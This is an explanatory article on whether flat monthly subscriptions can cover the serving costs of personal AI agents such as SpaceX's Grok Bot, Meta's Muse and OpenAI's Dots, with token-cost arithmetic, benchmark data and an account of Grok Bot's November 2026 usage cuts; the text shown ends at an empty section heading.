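# The November 2026 debate over whether subscriptions can pay for personal AI agents

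## Personal agents and the plans that sell them

A personal AI agent is a service that carries out multi-step tasks for one user across websites, email and apps, sometimes without being asked. SpaceX, Meta and OpenAI each launched one in August or September 2026, and all three charged a fixed monthly price for heavier use. A dispute over whether such a price can cover the cost began on 1 November 2026, when SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied on the social network X to a customer who wanted a reset because their allowance for Grok Bot, SpaceX's agent, had run out four days early. "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to ..." Musk wrote. Osmonbekov (2026) reported the reply in *Grok Bot is growing fast*, published in the business magazine Fortune on 3 November. Osmonbekov described the cost of agents as a problem facing AI companies in general, and also cited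 a comment by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Meta's agent, Muse, was costly to run. On 2 December OpenAI, by contrast, added its agent, Dots, to its $20 plan.

### The terms of the dispute

Technology companies present agents as the step after chatbots, which answer questions but take no action for the user. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the example of a work email, where a chatbot helps with the wording but an agent can in theory receive the colleague's message, figure out what the user might want to say and send the reply. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices without being asked that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the store's price-match policy and begins a refund request once the user approves.

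Each of those steps needs inference, which means running an AI model after it has been trained. Companies measure and price inference in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Zitron (2026), in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense*, puts a token at about three-quarters of a word. Developers who build on a model through its programming interface, or API, pay a public price per token, called the API list price. In April 2026, the list price for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model was $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. Many of the more startling estimates of what a subscriber costs a company use this list price instead of what the company itself spends.

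The serving cost is what a company spends to run a product for its users. For a chatbot, this is mostly inference. Grok Bot, Muse and Dots need more inference than a chatbot because they take more steps. They also come with a computer in the cloud, where the agent can keep working after the user closes the app.

To meet this cost, the company charges a flat-rate subscription, a monthly price that does not rise with use. The plan usually has a usage allowance, which is the amount of use included in a set period, such as five hours or a week. Users see this allowance as a percentage. Zitron, a fierce critic of the AI industry, objects to these percentages because they hide what anything costs. When a company changes its limits, he writes, its customers scramble to work out how much they can still do.

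He also has a more basic objection to flat rates. A gym can sell memberships because it knows roughly what equipment, staff and water will cost over a period, but the cost of an AI subscriber varies wildly, since one person runs an occasional search while another has the model rework a whole codebase. He describes the risk fairly but does not prove that a flat price cannot work. Light users can pay for heavy ones if there are not too many heavy users and they do not use too much, and a company can cap each person's use. Zitron replies that every remedy makes the product worse, whether the company lowers limits, moves people to smaller models or reduces how much text a model can take in at once.

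### Grok Bot, Muse and Dots

The table shows what an individual pays for each of the three agents. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) listed the Grok Bot prices the day after Musk's remark. The prices for Muse and Dots are from their launches.

| Agent | Company | Launch | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot | SpaceX | 11 August 2026 | $30, $100 or $200 |
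| Muse | Meta | 8 September 2026 | Free, with paid plans at $20 and $100 |
| Dots | OpenAI | 29 September 2026 | Part of ChatGPT Pro, at $100, $200 or $500 |

Grok Bot resembles an office more than the other two do. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes a team of "Bots" that share a cloud computer, sign in to the tools a customer already uses and come back when something needs approval. After a user shows a Bot a job once, the Bot saves the steps as a routine it can run by itself. Several Bots can work in parallel under another Bot that manages them, and they pass work to one another in a group chat. SpaceX's staff had used the prototype to process emailed invoices. They had also used it to reproduce a software bug, file a ticket and hand the repair to a second Bot.

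Grok Bot began as a beta for subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy or to the Ultra or Teams Premium plans of the coding tool Cursor. By November anyone could have it for $30 a month. According to xAI's *Pricing* page, as it stood late that month, each subscriber has one pool of usage for Cursor and for Grok's chat, image, voice and Bot features, and the pool refills weekly. The $30 plan (Premium) includes four times as much usage as the $8 Plus plan, which does not include Grok Bot. The $100 plan (Super) includes fifteen times as much as Plus, and the $200 plan (Ultra) fifty times. A dollar buys almost twice as much usage on Ultra as on Premium, so the customers who are likely to use the most get the best rate. Subscribers who run out can buy a top-up or wait for the refill.

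Grok Bot comes from SpaceX's AI business, which goes by several names. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, his AI developer (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites people familiar with the deal as saying that xAI made up $250 billion of the combined company's $1.25 trillion valuation. The pricing page and many headlines still use "xAI". The launch post for Grok Bot uses "SpaceXAI", some TechSpot headlines use "SpaceXSI", and Fortune refers to SpaceX's "Super Intelligence" division.

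Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, aimed Muse at a much wider public. Adults in the United States can message the agent in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives examples from private life, such as selling a car for more or turning a recipe video into a grocery list. Meta runs a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer in its cloud, for each user's agent, including those of users who pay nothing. A second agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

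Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Muse's free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that the paid tiers, meant for "real power users", help cover the cost of computing, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse had no advertising, though Wang said the company was exploring commerce as another source of revenue. A $30 subscription to SpaceX's Grok Bot has to cover the average subscriber's use, while Meta's paying minority would also have to cover a large number of free users, unless commerce or Meta's other businesses make up the difference.

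OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a personal agent called Dots at DevDay, its annual developer event. A user gives a "dot" a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do on its own. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) described assistants that users can reach through text, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and that contact the user only when something needs review. The agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, and had its own cloud computer.

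Keverenge (2026) noted in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that using Dots on a personal account at first required a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. OpenAI also offered Dots on its Business Premium plan, and to large organizations as a beta. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Each Pro or Business Premium user got one dot, and OpenAI planned to sell more but had not set a price. When Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why the launch was for Pro subscribers only, he said that the feature was compute-intensive and that a limited rollout would help the company and its users learn how people use it.

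Forlini wrote that conversations with dots did not count toward ChatGPT's usage limits. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), this exemption applied only "for the next month", after which the company would publish terms for each plan. Early subscribers therefore could not tell how much of their allowance the agent would later use.

### How companies metered paid AI plans before August 2026

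The prices consumers now expect to pay for AI were not calculated from costs. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in February 2023. Altman later told Bloomberg Businessweek that he believed the company had tested $20 and $42, and that people had found $42 a little too much. He said nobody had done a rigorous pricing study. In late 2024 he chose the $200 price of ChatGPT Pro himself and expected it to make money. The plan then offered unlimited access to o1, OpenAI's latest model. On 5 January 2025 he wrote on X that "we are currently losing money on openai pro subscriptions!" and that people were using the plan much more than the company had expected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions* that Altman was open to charging by use instead.

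Altman did not say how large the loss was or which costs he was counting. The plan lost money even though it cost ten times as much as Plus. A high flat price with no usage cap presumably attracts people who plan to use it heavily.

Coding agents let subscribers run up costs even while asleep. Anthropic sells subscriptions to its Claude models that include Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 the company announced weekly limits for its paid plans, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, recorded its explanation. Some customers were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7", and one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If the figure is in dollars, that is at least a hundred times the monthly price. It probably values the tokens at the API list price, in which case Anthropic's own cost was lower, but even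 a cost far below list price would have meant a heavy loss on that customer.

The new limits took effect on 28 August 2025. Anthropic already had a limit that reset every five hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) reports that the company added one weekly cap across all models and another for Claude Opus 4 alone. A five-hour cap limits bursts of use, but someone who leaves an agent running day and night gets a fresh allowance several times a day, and only a longer limit restrains the total. Anthropic estimated that the weekly cap would allow between 40 and 80 hours of use for Claude Sonnet 4.

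Anthropic expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, but many developers took the news badly. VentureBeat reported complaints that the company was punishing more people for the actions of a few, and the limits raised the question of how businesses would run long projects. The caps remained in 2026, but Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) raised the weekly limit in Claude Code by half from 13 May to 19 July, while leaving the five-hour limit unchanged. According to Zitron, Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, said in April 2026 that the company had built its Max subscriptions for heavy chat, not for what people were now doing with its agents.

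GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, made a deeper change. Its coding assistant, Copilot, had given subscribers 300 "premium requests" a month. Each time a user asked Copilot to do something, it used one request, or more than one with the stronger models. This unit is flawed because it ignores a request's length. On 27 April 2026, GitHub announced that it would count tokens instead (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*).

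In *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing*, GitHub (2026) kept plan prices the same but gave each monthly plan credits equal to its price ($10 on the $10 plan, $39 on the $39 plan). Each task uses credits according to its tokens, at the model's API list price. At Claude Opus 4.7's price, a task with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would use $7.50, or three-quarters of the $10 plan's monthly credits. One Copilot user cited by Zitron estimated that a single request under the old system used about $11 in tokens, more than that plan's credits for a whole month. GitHub also stopped letting subscribers fall back on a cheaper model after they had used up their premium requests. In *Updates to GitHub Copilot billing and plans*, GitHub (2026) confirmed that the new billing was live for all plans on 1 June and that customers could keep spending after their credits ran out.

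The company's reason was the spread of agents. Copilot had grown from an assistant inside a code editor into a system that can work alone for hours, yet a quick question and a session of several hours could cost the customer the same. GitHub wrote that it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" and that the request model was "no longer sustainable". Musk would use almost the same word six months later.

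Zitron does not accept that agents were the cause. He argues that Microsoft had been selling Copilot below cost for three years, citing an October 2023 Wall Street Journal report. In it, an unnamed person familiar with the figures said that in the first months of 2023 GitHub was losing an average of more than $20 a month per user on a $10 plan, and that some users cost it as much as $80. If the figures are right, flat prices were already failing to cover costs before coding agents spread. But the figures come from one source and cover only a few months, and they are consistent with GitHub's account, in which agents made an existing subsidy much more expensive.

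Zitron goes further, arguing that nobody can ever sell a service built on a language model at a flat monthly price. GitHub's new terms are evidence against so broad a claim. Every plan still includes code completion, which suggests the next few words or lines as a programmer types, and using it takes no credits. GitHub evidently thought it could still charge a flat rate for small, fairly predictable jobs, and it charged for long ones by usage.

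Personal agents do the long jobs, but when SpaceX, Meta and OpenAI launched theirs a few months later, they still charged fixed monthly prices, with more use on the more expensive plans. Their pricing resembled Anthropic's for Claude Code rather than GitHub's.

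## The cost of an agent sold at a fixed price

Musk gave no figures for what Grok Bot costs or earns, as TechSpot noted the next day. But the list prices of AI models and several recent experiments allow a rough estimate of what one agent task costs and how many tasks a subscription can pay for.

### One task, step by step

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks. In one, the agent has to pick a restaurant where four friends can have dinner that evening. It has 180 files to search, including a group chat about allergies and budgets, a saved web page that lists one restaurant as open, and an email confirming a private party there that night.

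The agent's software first sends the model its standing instructions, a description of the tools it can use and the user's request. The model responds with an action, such as opening the group chat. The software opens the chat and adds the text to everything it has already sent, then sends all of it again because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The model reads all of this and chooses another action, and this repeats until the model writes its recommendation.

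The model rereads the earlier text at every step, so long tasks are far more expensive than short ones. If each step adds s tokens, the model reads s tokens at the first step, 2s at the second and ns at step n, for a total of s × n(n + 1)/2. At 2,000 tokens a step, a 40-step task needs 1.64 million tokens of input, although the agent has gathered only 80,000 tokens of text. Doubling the task to 80 steps almost quadruples the input, to 6.48 million tokens.

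Companies lower the cost through caching. When a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the company can reuse its stored calculations for that text and charges about a tenth of the usual input price for it, according to *Silent and Costly* (2026). In the 40-step task, 1.56 million of the 1.64 million tokens are repeats. But the reuse stops at the first difference, so if the software puts the current time at the top of its instructions, everything after it counts as new.

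In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured how much caching saved on research tasks in which an agent repeatedly searched the web. They ran 40 sessions in each setting with each of four models. To measure the cost without caching, they put a random identifier at the start of the instructions. Caching cut the bill by 79% to 81% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but by only 28% to 41% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the savings came from caching the 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions that opened every session.

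The table below applies OpenAI's prices to the example. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list for developers, listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens of new input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Storing text in the cache for half an hour cost $12.50 per million tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol cost a fifth as much for new input, storage and output, and a tenth as much for cached input. The calculation assumes that the model writes 200 tokens at each step and that all repeated text comes from the cache.

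| | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1.64 million | 6.48 million |
| GPT-6 Astra without caching | $16.80 | $65.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra with caching | $2.96 | $9.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol without caching | $3.36 | $13.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with caching | $0.44 | $1.19 |

Caching cuts these bills by more than 80%, but repeated text still grows with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the length of the cached Astra task triples its cost. The price of cached input therefore matters a great deal for agents. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra for new input and output and 60% cheaper for cached input, which cuts the cost of the 40-step task from $2.96 to $1.74.

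Developers can also have the agent summarize its history instead of carrying all of it forward. OpenAI's large business customers have a reason to do this, because they generally pay double for input once a request passes 272,000 tokens. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a task would reach that point after 136 steps.

### How many tokens agents use

At this rate, the everyday tasks that Koc and colleagues set took fewer than 40 steps on average. They based the tasks on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants and ran them 53,100 times in November 2026, using 12 models and five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. An average run used 192,000 input tokens and 7,800 output tokens in Pi, the most economical harness, and 500,000 and 10,800 in Anthropic's Claude Code. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads all the earlier ones, these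 inputs correspond to about 13 and 22 steps.

At list prices, an attempt cost an average of $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol, although their pass rates were close (62.5% and 61.4%). The cost also varied widely with the harness. An attempt with Astra averaged $0.60 in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. These costs are estimates, because Koc and colleagues had to guess which tokens came from the cache.

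In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 500 software repairs, four times with each of eight models. The agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. In their cost breakdown for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest expense at every stage, even though a cached token costs a small fraction of what an output token does.

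Costs also varied when the agent repeated the same repair. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off, and in the expensive runs the agent often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Expensive repairs were also hard to identify in advance. Among the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair they expected to take over an hour. The models' forecasts of their own token use were only weakly related to the actual amounts and were usually too low.

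Bai and colleagues conclude that subscriptions suit chatbots, whose typical user needs a limited and predictable number of tokens, and that charging by use will probably remain the most practical way to sell agents. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a company selling a monthly plan needs to predict the average subscriber's monthly use rather than the cost of each task. Random differences between tasks largely cancel out. Even if the cost of a task has a standard deviation as large as its average, the total for 100 independent tasks has a standard deviation of 10% of its average.

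Lasting differences in token use do not cancel out. Some subscribers always set long jobs, and some software wastes tokens on every job. *RealCompanion* (2026) reports an example of such waste from a test in which agents described people from their conversations. A Claude system processed 545.5 million tokens per run, while OpenAI's Codex reached the same accuracy with 17.7 million. A company can fix its own software, but it has less control over who subscribes.

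### The cloud computer and background work

The agent's cloud computer would add about $0.03 to the cost of an everyday task. OpenAI charges developers $0.12 for 20 minutes on a 4 GB machine, with a five-minute minimum. The median run in the tests by Koc and colleagues took less than three minutes even in the slowest harness, so it would be billed at the minimum.

At the same rate, leaving the machine on day and night would cost $259 a month, more than a $200 subscription brings in. A company presumably pays much less for its own machines and puts idle ones to sleep, but the machine running an always-available agent cannot sleep all the time.

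An agent running in the background also uses tokens when it has nothing to do. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by OpenClaw users, quotes one who had been paying for "48 heartbeats a day to silently check if anything was scheduled". Another complained that a message could use more than 100,000 input tokens when all they had written was "test".

If each of those 48 daily checks reads 20,000 tokens, a 30-day month of checks would cost $288 with GPT-6 Astra at the price for new input. If all the text came from the cache, they would cost $28.80 plus a storage charge. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, could do the same reading for $2.88 without caching. Even with caching, a company that uses its best model for routine checks could spend most of a $30 subscription before the user asks for anything.

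Much background work can wait, which makes it cheaper. For several models, OpenAI takes 30% off the token price of eligible background requests if the customer accepts a wait of up to two hours, and 40% off for a wait of up to eight. The company can presumably run these requests when its machines would otherwise be idle.

### How many tasks a subscription pays for

The full cost of a task is the sum of its token charges and machine time:

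cost per task = (new input × price) + (cached input × price) + (output × price) + machine time

The break-even number of tasks is the monthly price divided by this cost. A subscriber who runs more tasks than that costs the provider more than they pay. An average everyday task costs $1.13 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.22 with GPT-6.1 Sol, including $0.03 of machine time. The table shows how many complete tasks each subscription price covers at these costs.

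| Monthly price | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 17 | 90 |
| $30 | 26 | 136 |
| $100 | 88 | 454 |
| $200 | 176 | 909 |

At list prices, $20 a month pays for about one Astra task every other day or three Sol tasks a day. The Astra figure could range from 10 to 31 tasks a month depending on the harness alone. The $30 row is only a rough guide to Grok Bot, since SpaceX runs its own models and does not pay OpenAI's prices.

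The table counts attempts, including failed ones, and a dissatisfied user may ask the agent to try again. The pass rates are a poor guide to how often this would happen, because Koc and colleagues graded strictly. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but 331 failed solely because they did not name the files they had relied on, an omission most users would not have minded.

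The table also leaves out background checks and the cost of serving people who pay nothing. Willison noted in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and 50 million paying consumer subscribers in February 2026. If subscriptions also have to support the free service, the real break-even point is lower.

### Why a few heavy users decide the result

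A plan can lose money even when most of its subscribers stay below the break-even point. In an invented example, one hundred people each pay $30 a month for an agent, so the company takes in $3,000. Ninety of them cost $10 each to serve, and the other ten cost $300 each. The ten heavy users account for more than three-quarters of the total cost of $3,900, and the plan loses $900.

If the company caps use so that nobody costs more than $120, the total cost falls to $2,100 and the loss turns into a profit of $900. The heavy users still cost four times what they pay, but the $20 left over from each light user more than covers the difference. If all ten heavy users canceled over the cap, the profit would rise to $1,800, but the company would lose the customers most likely to buy a more expensive plan.

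A cap protects the company only while the mix of customers stays roughly the same. It raises the number of heavy users the plan can have without losing money from six to 18 of the hundred customers. The whole $900 profit would also disappear if the light users found the agent useful enough to rely on and their cost doubled to $20 each, even though none of them came near the cap.

Public data on how unevenly people use agents are scarce. Zitron quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, which in April 2026 put the average cost in businesses at about $13 per developer per active day, with 90% of users below $30. Earlier that month, the documentation gave those figures as $6 and $12. These are list-price figures for professional programmers, whose usage probably varies less than the general public's. They also don't show how much the top 10% use. The Claude Code customer who used "tens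 of thousands" of dollars' worth on a $200 plan in 2025 suggests that usage can be very high when the price is fixed.

### Three meanings of cost

All the dollar figures for tasks so far use the API list price. Zitron also counts tokens at this price when he writes that subscribers could use $8 or more of computing for every dollar they paid, but he treats that price as the true cost.

A company bases its list prices partly on what customers will pay and what competitors charge. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% while under pressure from cheap Chinese models (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). The cost of running Luna probably did not fall by 80% then. A model can also have more than one price. A million tokens of new input to GPT-6 Astra cost $10 at normal speed and $60 at the fastest.

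The company's running cost is what it spends on chips, electricity and rented servers to do the agent's work. A subscription loses money in the ordinary sense if this cost exceeds its price, but outsiders know little about the cost. OpenAI's cost of revenue, the expense of delivering its products, was $7.5 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot, but that total does not show what any one plan or feature cost.

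Outsiders can only estimate the gap between running cost and list price. The newsletter Fireside Alpha (2026) summarized a July discussion in which analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put Anthropic's gross margin on API sales at 85% or more, which means that at most 15 cents of each dollar of sales went on serving the customer. If OpenAI had the same margin, the average Astra task would cost it about $0.17 instead of the list price of $1.13. At that cost, $20 would cover about 117 tasks a month instead of 17, so a plan that seems to lose money at list prices may be profitable.

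Opportunity cost is the income a company gives up by using its computing capacity itself. When machines are idle, a subscriber's task displaces nothing and this cost is close to zero. When they are all busy, the task may displace one that a business would have paid the list price for. Willison points out that by spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to charge their large customers API prices, after years of steep discounts, so the capacity had a lucrative alternative use. SpaceX also has to choose between using its capacity and renting it out.

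Computing capacity was scarce when the dispute began. Forlini (2026), in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, doubted that there was enough to power personal agents as soon as the companies hoped. When capacity is scarce, a subscription can more than cover its running cost and still be a poor use of the machines, because they could earn more on other work. The company then has a reason to cut allowances or send tasks to cheaper models.

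### The $14,000 estimate

TechSpot's report on Musk's remark mentioned a June analysis by SemiAnalysis, which found that full use of a $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription could equate to $14,000 in API charges. SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding and agent tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*. It then calculated what the same tokens would have cost at API list prices.

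Codesota (2026) lists the results for all six plans. In June, TechSpot reported SemiAnalysis's estimates of how much of each allowance a subscriber could use before the company lost money.

| Plan | Monthly price | Full use at list price | Break-even share of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | about 20% |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | about 20% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | about 10% |
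| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 5.7% |

The $14,000 is a ceiling and does not measure average use, because SemiAnalysis set out to exhaust the plans. Tom's Guide noted that most subscribers come nowhere near their limits. At $1.10 each, $14,000 would buy more than 12,000 of the everyday tasks that Koc and colleagues ran with GPT-6 Astra, or over 400 a day. A programmer running several agents at once might use that much, but someone who wants help with email and dinner reservations would not.

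The figure values the tokens at retail prices, so it is not OpenAI's cost either. To calculate a break-even point, SemiAnalysis had to estimate what the companies spend. The top ChatGPT plan breaks even at 5.7% of $14,000, or about $800 of tokens at list price. If the $200 subscription just covers this much use, OpenAI's cost must be a quarter of the list price. The other five plans, from both OpenAI and Anthropic, imply the same ratio. The break-even shares therefore depend on a gross margin of 75%, which cannot be measured by using up subscriptions. With a margin of 85%, the top ChatGPT plan would break even at 9.5% of full use instead of 5.7%.

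Codesota errs in the opposite direction by assuming that OpenAI at least breaks even on a subscriber who uses the whole allowance. From this it infers that the running cost is at most 1.4% of the list price. It calls the assumption conservative, but a company can knowingly lose money on its heaviest customers if the others make up for it, as in the invented example. OpenAI's early losses on ChatGPT Pro are also evidence against the assumption.

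An independent check suggests that the ceiling was high, though perhaps not as high as SemiAnalysis found. hamy.xyz's *How Much OpenCode + GPT 5.6 Usage Do You Get* describes a programmer on the $100 ChatGPT plan who used 75% of a week's allowance in three days of work with GPT-5.6 Sol. The log showed 407 million tokens, about 90% of them cached, worth $413 at list prices. Using the whole allowance every week would come to about $2,200 a month, well below SemiAnalysis's $3,500 but 22 times the price of the plan. One person's log is not enough to show which estimate is right, especially since the model and its price had changed since June.

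SemiAnalysis's estimate for the $200 OpenAI plan had fallen to about $12,000 by July, according to Fireside Alpha. In the autumn, OpenAI reduced the allowance for new $200 subscriptions but let existing customers keep the old one until 29 October. The $14,000 figure that reappeared in November was based on an allowance that new customers could no longer buy. It also predated Dots, so it could not include the cost of running one.

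Even so, the measurement is strong evidence that heavy users of the old plan cost OpenAI more than they paid. The subscription was $200, while $14,000 worth of tokens would have cost the company $3,500 to serve at a 75% margin, or $2,100 at an 85% margin.

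## Grok Bot's growth, its usage cuts and Musk's statement

On SpaceX's third-quarter earnings call on 20 October, twelve days before he called Grok Bot's costs unsustainable, Musk said the agent was "seeing the fastest growth of a product that I've ever seen in my life." Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told analysts that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, double the number in September. Osmonbekov reported that businesses were the fastest-growing category and used the agent for IT, sales, marketing and engineering.

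Outside estimates also point to rapid growth. IT之家's *连续16天增长创纪录* (2026), a Chinese report using data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, put Grok Bot's daily users at under 100,000 in early September and above 600,000 by 26 October, after 16 consecutive days of growth. This run roughly coincided with a wider release on 12 October, when new customers became able to subscribe through X, starting at $30 a month. Grok Bot had no free tier, so all users except those on a trial were paying.

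The wider release probably lowered what the average customer paid. During the beta, Grok Bot came only with some of the most expensive Grok and Cursor plans. After 12 October, SpaceX was adding customers at $30, and the usage cuts came less than three weeks later.

### Why rising use was a problem

Musk also boasted on the call, "We're seeing users use it more per week, not use it less." A company that charges by the token would earn more from heavier use, but at a flat price it raises SpaceX's costs without raising its revenue. If someone on the $30 plan costs $20 a month to serve, SpaceX earns $10. If that person's use rises by half and each unit of use costs the same as before, SpaceX earns nothing. With any further rise, it loses money on that subscriber, and the faster it signs up similar users, the more it loses.

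Weekly allowances limit this, and subscribers who reach the limit may move to a more expensive plan. But larger plans give more use per dollar, so SpaceX earns less per unit of use from a customer who uses the whole allowance both before and after upgrading. It gains from the upgrade only if the customer leaves enough of the larger allowance unused, or if serving a full allowance was already profitable.

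### The weekend of 31 October

Over the Halloween weekend, some subscribers woke up to find their weekly allowance gone, although they had not used Grok Bot overnight. Several wrote on X that their usage had gone from 50% to 100%, according to Сизов (2026), in *Ілон Маск обмежує ліміти Grok Bot через «неприйнятно високі» витрати*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. TechSpot reported that another user said their usage had gone from 56% to 100% in an hour, and that one said SpaceX had halved the cap.

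A halved allowance would explain most of these figures. The meter shows usage so far as a percentage of the week's allowance. If SpaceX halves the allowance mid-week, everyone's percentage doubles at once, even if they are asleep. Someone at 50% would go to 100%, and someone at 56% to 112%, which the meter presumably shows as 100%. In a column that Ghedin (2026) republished in Portuguese as *Elon Musk admite que o Grok Bot custa caro demais para operar*, the critic David Gerard mentioned another user whose meter went from 33% to 66%.

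Gerard also quoted a customer who complained on Cursor's user forum that their meter went from 74% to 77%, then to 100%, back to 77% and up to 100% again while they worked. Some of SpaceX's servers may have still been applying the old allowance while others had switched to the new one, or it may have been a software fault.

One Reddit user calculated from their own usage that Grok Bot had become about three times as expensive. If that were true for everyone, the allowance would have fallen to a third of its earlier size, and the user who jumped from 33% to 66% would have jumped to 99%. Both accounts could be right if SpaceX cut some plans more than others, or if it also began deducting more of the allowance for the same task. TechSpot could not establish whether the cuts affected only the cheapest plan or all of them.

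All these numbers come from users' posts. People whose meter looked normal had no reason to post, so the posts do not show how many of the 800,000 lost part of their allowance. An overnight rise does not by itself prove that the limit changed, because Grok Bot can run saved routines while its owner is away. But routines are unlikely to have doubled several people's percentages so neatly.

Use of Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, is another possible explanation. By late November, Cursor and Grok Bot shared a weekly usage pool, so a day of programming in Cursor would leave less for Grok Bot. It is unclear whether they already shared a pool on 31 October. *머스크 “그록 봇 서빙 비용, 매출 대비 지속 불가능”* (송, 2026), a Korean report from 2 November, describes Grok Bot as part of either a SuperGrok subscription or a Cursor plan, each with its own weekly allowance for the agent. Either SpaceX merged the allowances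 during November or the report, which relied on another outlet, was mistaken.

### What Musk wrote

The customer whose allowance had run out four days early, an X user called DogecoinNorway, asked Musk for a reset at 20:11 UTC on 1 November. They wrote that many others had the same problem that week. "Normally I don't even reach 100%," they added, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became ‘unsustainably high’*.

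Musk answered 23 minutes later that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue." He did not say whether he would reset anyone's allowance. By the next day the post had about 5.8 million views.

Musk's use of "was" suggests he meant that SpaceX had already lowered the allowances because costs had been too high. If so, he was describing Grok Bot before the cuts and did not say whether the agent still cost too much afterwards. Gerard joked that Musk might simply have tired of his toy.

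Sizov writes that Musk confirmed the jumps were not a glitch. Musk's sentence doesn't mention a glitch or a change in limits, but he was answering someone who had run out of allowance, and his reply makes little sense unless SpaceX had reduced what subscribers got. SpaceX therefore almost certainly cut the allowance, although a fault may have made the jumps worse on some meters.

Later that day Musk replied to another complaint by asking whether a plan with more usage was too expensive. He did not call the cuts sensible or fair in either reply, or say how large they were. 송 notes that the website Basenor attributed a different remark to him, a joke that other people deserve some memory too. Basenor took it to mean that SpaceX was spreading its computing capacity among more users. Four other outlets quoted the sentence about cost.

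Some Reddit users were angry that SpaceX had not warned them about the cuts. No such warning has come to light, and Musk had not mentioned the cuts in his main feed on X, where he was recommending Grok Bot for buying presents. SpaceX did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The phrase "indirect rug pull" spread among these users. In cryptocurrency slang, a rug pull is a scheme whose promoters attract buyers and then disappear with the money. Grok Bot's subscribers still had a working product at the same monthly price, but they complained that it now did less. If the allowance really was halved, the price of each unit of use had doubled. About 74 minutes after Musk's reply, Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, advised people enjoying subsidized AI subscriptions to prepare for a rug pull, though he did not name a company.

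A few subscribers took SpaceX's side. According to *Grok Bot暗暗砍额度，马斯克承认：成本难持续* (黄, 2026), one would rather the company charge a reasonable price than subsidize the agent, and expected customers to stay if it was good enough. Another proposed that SpaceX give each agent its own computer, email address and phone number and rent it to small businesses like an employee, for $12 an hour. At 160 hours a month, that would come to $1,920, almost ten times the price of the top plan.

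### SpaceX's accounts

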